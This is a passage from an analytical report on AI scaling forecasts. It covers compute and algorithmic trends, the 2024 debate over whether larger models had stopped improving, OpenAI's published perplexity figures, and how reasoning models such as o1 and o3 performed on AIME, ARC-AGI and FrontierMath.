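Aschenbrenner's forecast for compute is easier to check than his forecast for abilities. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of findings up to November 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. This is 3.3-fold growth a year. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer each year. If that continued, the largest run possible at one site would grow about 3.9-fold a year, almost exactly matching the old trend.

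To stay on the trend, the largest training run would have to grow from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 to roughly 10^27 by late 2026. Developers could train models that large only if they had enough data centre capacity, and they may use much of what they have for other things. Epoch AI later estimated that the US had 5 gigawatts of capacity for AI, and that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI's power. The 2030 projection had assumed that a company could put 80% of its capacity into one run, which gave the run 8 gigawatts. If the company used only a third, the run would have a little over 3 gigawatts and be about 2.4 times smaller. With compute growing fourfold a year, the largest run would reach the original size less than eight months later.

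The supply of AI computing power has grown at a rate in the upper half of the range that Epoch AI projected in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year, so the total computing power sold would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only if the developer takes a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they had room to expand. But if the supply grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer that starts with 10% of it and grows fourfold a year would need all of it after about five years. Spending has risen just as steeply. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter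 of 2026 alone.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, again concludes that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue to 2030. It lists possible causes of a slowdown, including a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency, the other part of effective compute, is much harder to measure. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. The result depends on the level they choose and on whether they count the compute used to train a model or to run it.

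Genewein and colleagues collect several such estimates. The compute needed to train a model to match the image recognition of AlexNet, a 2012 system, has fallen about threefold a year. Studies of language models found similar or somewhat faster progress, though over a shorter period. An estimate based on many benchmarks puts progress at about sixfold a year for recent models. Anything that raises a model's benchmark scores contributes to this estimate, including better post-training. If Aschenbrenner's sum used the sixfold figure and then added unhobbling, it would probably count some of the same gains twice.

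The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster still, by 5 to 10 times a year since 2023 in one study and 13 times a year in another that averaged tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Better algorithms explain only part of this fall, which also reflects cheaper hardware, more efficient ways of serving many users at once, and competition between companies. For openly released models, the part due to better algorithms is only about threefold a year.

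Small differences between these estimates compound quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives about 11, and round down. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the product doubles to over 22, and after four years effective compute is 16 times what the lower rate would give. Both rates are at least as high as Aschenbrenner's, so his assumptions about compute and algorithms have held up well.

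### The human brain and the limits of physics

None of these trends shows where improvement must end. The human brain is useful evidence because it proves that a physical system can learn to do everything people can do. Researchers can compare its needs with those of an AI model.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that AI developers' learning algorithms were worse than the brain's. The brain is commonly estimated to perform the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so Erdil puts a lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 20 times that. He argues that leading developers already had enough compute to train and run a system on the brain's scale, and enough data for most tasks, but their models still could not do much of what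 people do.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ, which weakens the comparison. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. By that estimate, GPT-4 used only about twice as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

In a rough research note, Forethought uses the lower brain estimate to calculate how far software could improve. It considers a hypothetical "GPT-6" trained with 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. If each calculation in that model were as useful as one in the brain, algorithms could become at least 100,000 times as efficient. The brain is also unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and the brain evolved under biological constraints. Forethought adds another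 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The figure of 12 orders of magnitude is a loose guess, because nobody knows how useful each calculation in such a model would be. The room for improvement would be larger if the model turned out less capable than a person, and smaller if more capable. Algorithms would take about 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude if they improved threefold each year, or about 15 years if they improved sixfold.

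The calculation for chips is more reliable. By Landauer's principle, a joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more, so Forethought assumes 10. That allows at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the 10^13 that current chips perform. The roughly millionfold limit for conventional computing comes from this calculation.

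More energy would allow more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the whole economy by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI chips by a factor of about 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth add up to about 23 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine.

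These numbers are too large to help with a forecast for 2030. They mostly rule out the claim that the models of 2024 were close to a limit set by physics. Forethought also notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit would.

Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude that the intelligence of AI is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. Computers can run faster, hold more in working memory and make exact copies of what they have learned, and these advantages increase with compute. They also describe a theoretical upper limit, an idealised agent called AIXI. It considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates those weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent does better on average across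 all those worlds, given the same weights.

No real computer can run AIXI, so it doesn't show how far an actual system can go. Known algorithms that approximate it improve with more compute, but the simplest need rapidly growing amounts for each further gain.

Other limits would apply to any AI, however intelligent. Some mathematical questions have no answer that a program can find, and some problems take too long to solve exactly. Measurements have limited precision, which restricts prediction and control. Experiments on living organisms or whole economies take time, and so does building things.

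### Forecasts that start from present abilities

Erdil's essay is mainly about how people forecast AI. He distinguishes between extrapolating from what AI can already do and asking what a task demands, using the brain as a guide. Extrapolation often works well for tasks on which AI is already minimally competent. For tasks AI cannot do at all, he argues, extrapolation produces forecasts that are too low, because people imagine a better version of current systems.

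He gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in 20 years, and extrapolating their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. In a well-known 2013 study of automation, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write out rules for every contingency. Neural networks that learn from examples soon made that assumption obsolete. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not include answering questions, writing programs or doing mathematics, all prominent abilities by 2025.

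Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. He assumed that automation would pay for itself on 23% of those and cut their total cost by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives 0.7%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for improved versions of existing language models, but objects that the 20% should grow as AI learns to do other work.

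The examples are persuasive about one kind of error, but Erdil chose them to illustrate his point, and he does not compare how often each type of forecast has come true. Predictions that machines would soon match people also have a long record of failure. His argument supports a wider range of possible outcomes more strongly than an early date.

Even with enough compute and data, developers still need a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and Erdil also estimates the chance that they will find one by 2030. Evolution found one, and thermodynamic limits suggest that it used far less than 10^45 FLOP. Erdil estimates that people had used 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP on AI so far, and assumes that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are 15 such increases between 10^30 and 10^45. He expected total compute to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is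 three of the 15 increases, so the chance of success by then is 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

Erdil says the remaining 10% should be higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm by using more compute than the brain does. But the result depends almost entirely on assigning the same probability to every tenfold increase in compute. An upper limit on the compute evolution used is very weak evidence of how much a directed search by human researchers needs. Human-level AI by 2030 is still much less likely than not on Erdil's basic calculation.

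### Why a possible ability may take decades

An ability can be physically possible and still be a long way off. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. It also argues that natural text will run out at about the same time, and that training models to reason may mostly draw out abilities they already have. If AI still lacks certain crucial abilities by then, the post suggests, reaching them could take decades. Matching the scaling of the first six years or so after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would take another 20 to 25 years.

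The figures in Genewein and colleagues' estimate imply a slowdown of about this size. If investment stops growing, only the 1.5-fold yearly gain from hardware remains, and a tenfold increase in compute takes 5.7 years instead of 1.7. Even 5.7 years may be optimistic, since Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* warns that chip progress has already stalled on some measures and will soon meet physical limits on others.

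Better algorithms could still raise effective compute, but the research behind them may get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. AI systems that do research could offset this, since companies can add copies of a program much faster than they can train people. Those systems would still have to wait for experimental results.

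Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible limit that more compute might not remove. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. An AI that had to form such concepts for itself would need to test them against the physical world, so its progress would depend partly on how fast experiments can run. They present this limit as a hypothesis, and think the current approach to AI could either reach its natural limits by the end of the decade or continue well beyond human ability.

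Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research, but is less convinced that many highly capable AI workers would be enough to produce radically new technologies within a couple of years.

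## November 2024: reports that larger models were improving less

Forecasts of ever larger training runs mattered because developers expected those runs to keep producing much better models. Within about a week in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that people inside the leading AI companies had begun to doubt this. Staff had trained larger models that were less of an improvement than they had hoped.

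### What staff told reporters

Most of the reporting concerned Orion, the model OpenAI was developing to follow GPT-4. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes a report by The Information in which OpenAI employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at others, such as coding. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes another passage from the report, in which an employee said Orion might cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models.

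Bloomberg's article, as republished by TechCentral, cited two people familiar with Orion. OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September, and the model had not performed as well as the company wanted. It did poorly on programming questions it had not seen in training, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. The sources did not consider Orion as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI was still partway through months of post-training, so the sources were judging an unfinished model.

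The evidence about the other two companies was thinner. Three people told Bloomberg that Google's next version of Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. Two said Anthropic was having trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its planned series. One of them said the model did better than its predecessor on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" from its web pages about the model. A spokesman called this a marketing decision to show only available models. Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress, and OpenAI declined to comment.

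Reuters separately cited three sources who described delays and disappointing results at major AI companies trying to outperform GPT-4. The sources mostly compared the results with what they had expected. Bloomberg published no test scores, training losses or amounts of compute for the unreleased models, so outsiders could not tell whether the models were weak or the expectations were too high.

### Sutskever, Marcus and the denials

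Ilya Sutskever's comments carried more weight because he gave his name and had long been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. He had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". In December, in a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, he predicted the end of pretraining as the field knew it. He said data was the limit, because computers keep getting more powerful but there is only one internet. He suggested AI agents, synthetic data and more compute for each answer as possible ways forward.

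Sutskever was therefore predicting a change of method, not an end to progress. Obsolete points out that he also had a commercial interest in this prediction, because his new company had far less money than its competitors and would benefit if people stopped believing that the largest training run would produce the best model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the field, had made a broader claim in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, in an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a large step, he wrote, but more than a year after GPT-4 several companies had models of about the same quality and none had clearly moved ahead. The models also still made up facts and reasoned unreliably, and Marcus did not expect more data and compute to fix this.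 When the reports about Orion appeared, he took them as confirmation.

Marcus was right that progress at the top had paused. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. However, hardly anyone had yet tested what a much larger model could do, and a pause among models of similar size is weak evidence about the effects of scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the very largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which comes to more than fiftyfold over the same period.

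Altman responded to the reports by posting "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, was more careful. In a podcast that week, he called scaling laws empirical regularities that he would bet on but was not certain of, and said a shortage of data could stop them. Both men led companies that depended on investors, and Platformer notes that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Its writer was still inclined to believe Amodei, reasoning that many people at a company so concerned about safety might welcome a slowdown and would say so.

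### Three claims about diminishing returns

People who said that scaling had "hit a wall" could mean any of three things:

- The loss had stopped falling as the scaling law predicts, so the formula itself had failed.
- The loss was falling as predicted, but a lower loss no longer made models as much more useful as it once had.
- Models still improved with size, but each improvement had become too expensive to be worth buying.

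The anonymous staff were mostly talking about usefulness. They compared Orion's answers with those of earlier models and complained about one particular skill, coding. The source at Anthropic was talking about value for money. Sutskever's remark that results had "plateaued" could refer to the loss or to what the models could do. No one clearly said in the published statements that anyone had measured a loss above the scaling law's prediction, although many readers understood the news that way.

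People often added a fourth claim to these three, that scaling would never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The usual evidence for it is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

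The question gives no date or rate of improvement. The 76% could include a researcher who expected models to improve very quickly for ten years and then need one new idea, as well as one who thought progress had already stopped. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old, so someone who considered them a new method could be optimistic about them and still give the same answer. The survey shows that most of these researchers doubted that scale alone would be enough, which is compatible with any speed of progress.

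### What ten times the compute should do

The scaling law shows how much improvement people should have expected from Orion. In the 2022 formula, the loss above the floor is A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That multiplies the first term, the penalty for limited size, by 3.16^−0.34, or 0.68, and the second term, the penalty for limited data, by 3.16^−0.28, or 0.72.

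For Chinchilla, the two penalties are about 0.084 and 0.163, which add up to 0.247. With ten times the compute, they shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, for a total of 0.175. The tenfold increase therefore removes about 29% of the excess loss, and each further tenfold increase removes about 29% of what remains.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Average probability given to the true token |
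|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 0.175 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 0.124 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 1.78 | 16.9% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.69 | 18.5% |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. OpenAI did not publish Orion's compute, but the name it eventually gave the model, GPT-4.5, suggests half a generation, or about ten times GPT-4's compute. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess loss, and another tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining half, so the second step reduces the loss less than a third as much as the first. Even if the scaling law held perfectly, Orion should have improved on GPT-4 much less, measured by loss, than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, which is almost exactly the comparison the employees quoted by The Information were making.

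The formula cannot show how much better the model should seem to a user. According to a write-up by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, the team that trained GPT-4.5 regarded pretraining as a form of compression, because a program that predicts text well must have found the patterns in it. On this view, a small reduction in loss can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and the team preferred loss to benchmark scores as a measure of progress.

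The same arithmetic explains why cost became a worry. Amodei had said that training a leading model would cost about $100 million in 2024 and $100 billion in the coming years. If compute prices stayed the same, this thousandfold increase in spending would remove about 64% of the excess loss. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, asked in October 2024 whether developers would really train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that the scaling paradigm breaks down at some point.

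### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model run at its highest setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
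| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

These scores fit what the anonymous staff had said. GPT-4.5 was far more accurate than GPT-4o on factual questions but scored only 7 points higher at fixing software. It scored higher on all four tests, so larger models were still improving. The comparison also understates the effect of scale, because GPT-4o included more than a year of improvements since the original GPT-4.

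The results looked disappointing mainly in comparison with o3-mini, which was much cheaper and did far better at mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5 was also 15 to 30 times as expensive as GPT-4o. OpenAI charged developers $75 for every million tokens they sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 for every million it generated, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after the launch.

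Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Its next release in the Opus line, its largest models, was Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The report about Gemini is harder to check because Bloomberg's sources did not identify the version, and an experimental Gemini model topped a popular leaderboard the day after the article appeared.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Epoch AI considers it very likely that OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation is that the techniques behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute became at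 least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

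OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt a great many tasks, and each attempt costs more with a larger model. Developers also have to collect suitable tasks and run many experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time for this, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

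If Epoch AI is right, the complaint about cost was partly justified, because although pretraining still worked, for a while the same money bought more improvement in post-training. That advantage could not last, since post-training was cheap only while it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training was growing tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from 1% of the pretraining budget to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that developers would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, although shortages of data or of suitable training tasks could prevent this.

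### OpenAI publishes its losses

For two years after the reports, outsiders could judge OpenAI's pretraining only by the finished products. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of the base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* charts their perplexity from GPT-3.5 onward.

Perplexity is another way to express the loss. If the loss is L, the perplexity is e^L, so log-perplexity is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the values are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 and can't be compared with it.

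GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

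Even the slow early decline was uneven. At 0.022 a year, log-perplexity would fall by about 0.08 in three and a half years, no more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose base model scored about as well as GPT-5.5's, from 2026.

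That exception is the best available evidence on whether larger models had stopped improving in 2024. When OpenAI did train a much larger model, its loss on code fell to a level that the company's later releases took more than a year to match. Code was the subject in which staff had found Orion weakest. Raschka (2026) reads the chart as evidence from inside a leading company for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The chart does contradict the claim that the loss had stopped falling. But OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so it is still unknown whether the loss fell by as much as a scaling law would predict.

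The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 also shows how much a model can improve without a lower loss. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, and thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. OpenAI warns that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. The line also stays level when a smaller, cheaper model matches GPT-4's loss, though that is progress too.

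The measurements themselves may be unreliable, because loss per token depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a 10% higher loss per token, or 1.00 instead of 0.91. That increase would more than cancel the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change, so the flat stretch may be partly an artefact. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve could result from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

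Comparisons between companies are harder still, since they use different data and different tokens. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample with the same kind of tokens, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

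The steep fall in 2026 may largely be catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to the post, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it applied two years of research to the new models at once and had plenty of unused computing capacity for larger runs. The post presents this as the default explanation unless another does better, not as an established fact. It is consistent with Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. OpenAI also attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, with a smaller contribution from AI doing some of the work.

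If this is correct, the average over the whole period is more informative than either fitted line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model at 0.76 in the second half of 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the early rate and a quarter of the recent one. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he does not know what they will be. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69, the midpoint of that range, would take five or six months at the recent rate, about a year and eight months at the average rate, and more than three years at the rate before 2026.

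## December 2024 onward: what reasoning models added

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, before the reports about Orion appeared in November. It was an early version of a model whose gains came from a different source. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher than GPT-4o on tests of mathematics, science and abstract puzzles, and forecasters began to ask how long this new source of gains would last.

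### How o1 learned to reason

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training only in outline. The model wrote out a chain of thought for each problem, and reinforcement learning strengthened the kinds of reasoning that worked. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail about its reasoning models in January 2025. Course slides from Stanford (2026) show that one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to every training question. On a mathematics problem, a program can check each final answer against the known one and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To score each solution, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.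 If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring solutions more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and must find harder ones as it improves.

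During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate. Longer reasoning more often led to a correct answer, so training made it more common. Training of this kind therefore prepares a model to benefit from extra compute when it answers questions.

On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, and outscored the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Epoch AI attributes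 o1's improvement over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of compute

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. One plotted it against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute spent on each answer. Both charts used a logarithmic scale for compute, and on both the points lay close to a straight line. This means that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points:

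accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

C is the compute, b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase, and a sets the starting level.

Differences in difficulty between problems are enough to produce a line like this. Suppose a model solves a fifth of the problems in a test about once in 10 attempts, another fifth once in 100, and so on up to once in 100,000. If someone can recognise a correct answer, 10 attempts at each problem will solve most of the easiest group, and 100 will solve most of the next. Each further 20 points requires ten times as many attempts. A single long chain of thought can behave similarly if the model has to try many more ideas on a hard problem before one works.

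This argument applies best to compute spent on answers. The line for training compute has less theoretical support, and in May 2025 Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. Neither line can continue past 100%, and Ord presumes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both show the middle of an S-curve.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's most striking evidence for o3 came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that before o3, o1 had reached 32%,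 and a system the researcher Jeremy Berman built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 53%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of compute.

| Setting | Score | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
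| Lower compute | 75.7% | 6 | 335,000 | $26 |
| Higher compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The costs for o3 are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version, and they have changed with the assumed price per token. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later used the much higher price of o1-pro, and then the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens. The figures in the table use the o3-pro price.

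Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Using 172 times the compute raised the score by 12 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. Ord finds that 30 points per tenfold increase is common on reasoning tests. Measuring in logits adjusts for scores rising more slowly near the top, but the gain was still only about a quarter of what his rule implies. One possible reason is that voting among attempts stops helping beyond a certain number, which the Stanford slides put below 100 for an earlier mathematics model.

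With only six attempts, o3 scored more than twice as high as o1, so most of its advantage came from the model itself. But OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Other methods were also doing well on the benchmark by then, and a large combination of low-compute competition entries could solve 81% of a separate private set.

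Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. In his view, earlier models mostly retrieved and applied patterns they had memorised, so no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to this score. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought for one that described the solution, probably with another model judging them. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

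### The o3 that people could use

The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. It used less compute for each answer, could process images, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, no better than Berman's system. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

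In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%. OpenAI had used a higher compute setting and possibly a better scaffolding program, and it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

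By then, people also had reason to question FrontierMath's independence. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI disclosed this only when o3 was announced, after many of the contributing mathematicians had finished their work without knowing. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set when it published this, a month after the o3 announcement. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised for the late disclosure (Fortune, 2025). In comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

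There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer with the solutions can also use them to choose between versions of a model, which would raise its score without any training on the problems. The December score of 25% was therefore weak evidence until someone else could reproduce it. Even the independent score of 10% was several times what earlier models had achieved, so o3 was a real advance in mathematical ability.

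A competition between people and AI helps show how hard the problems were. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average human team solved 19% of a small selection of problems, while o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, solved 22%. The human teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

### How long reinforcement learning could keep growing

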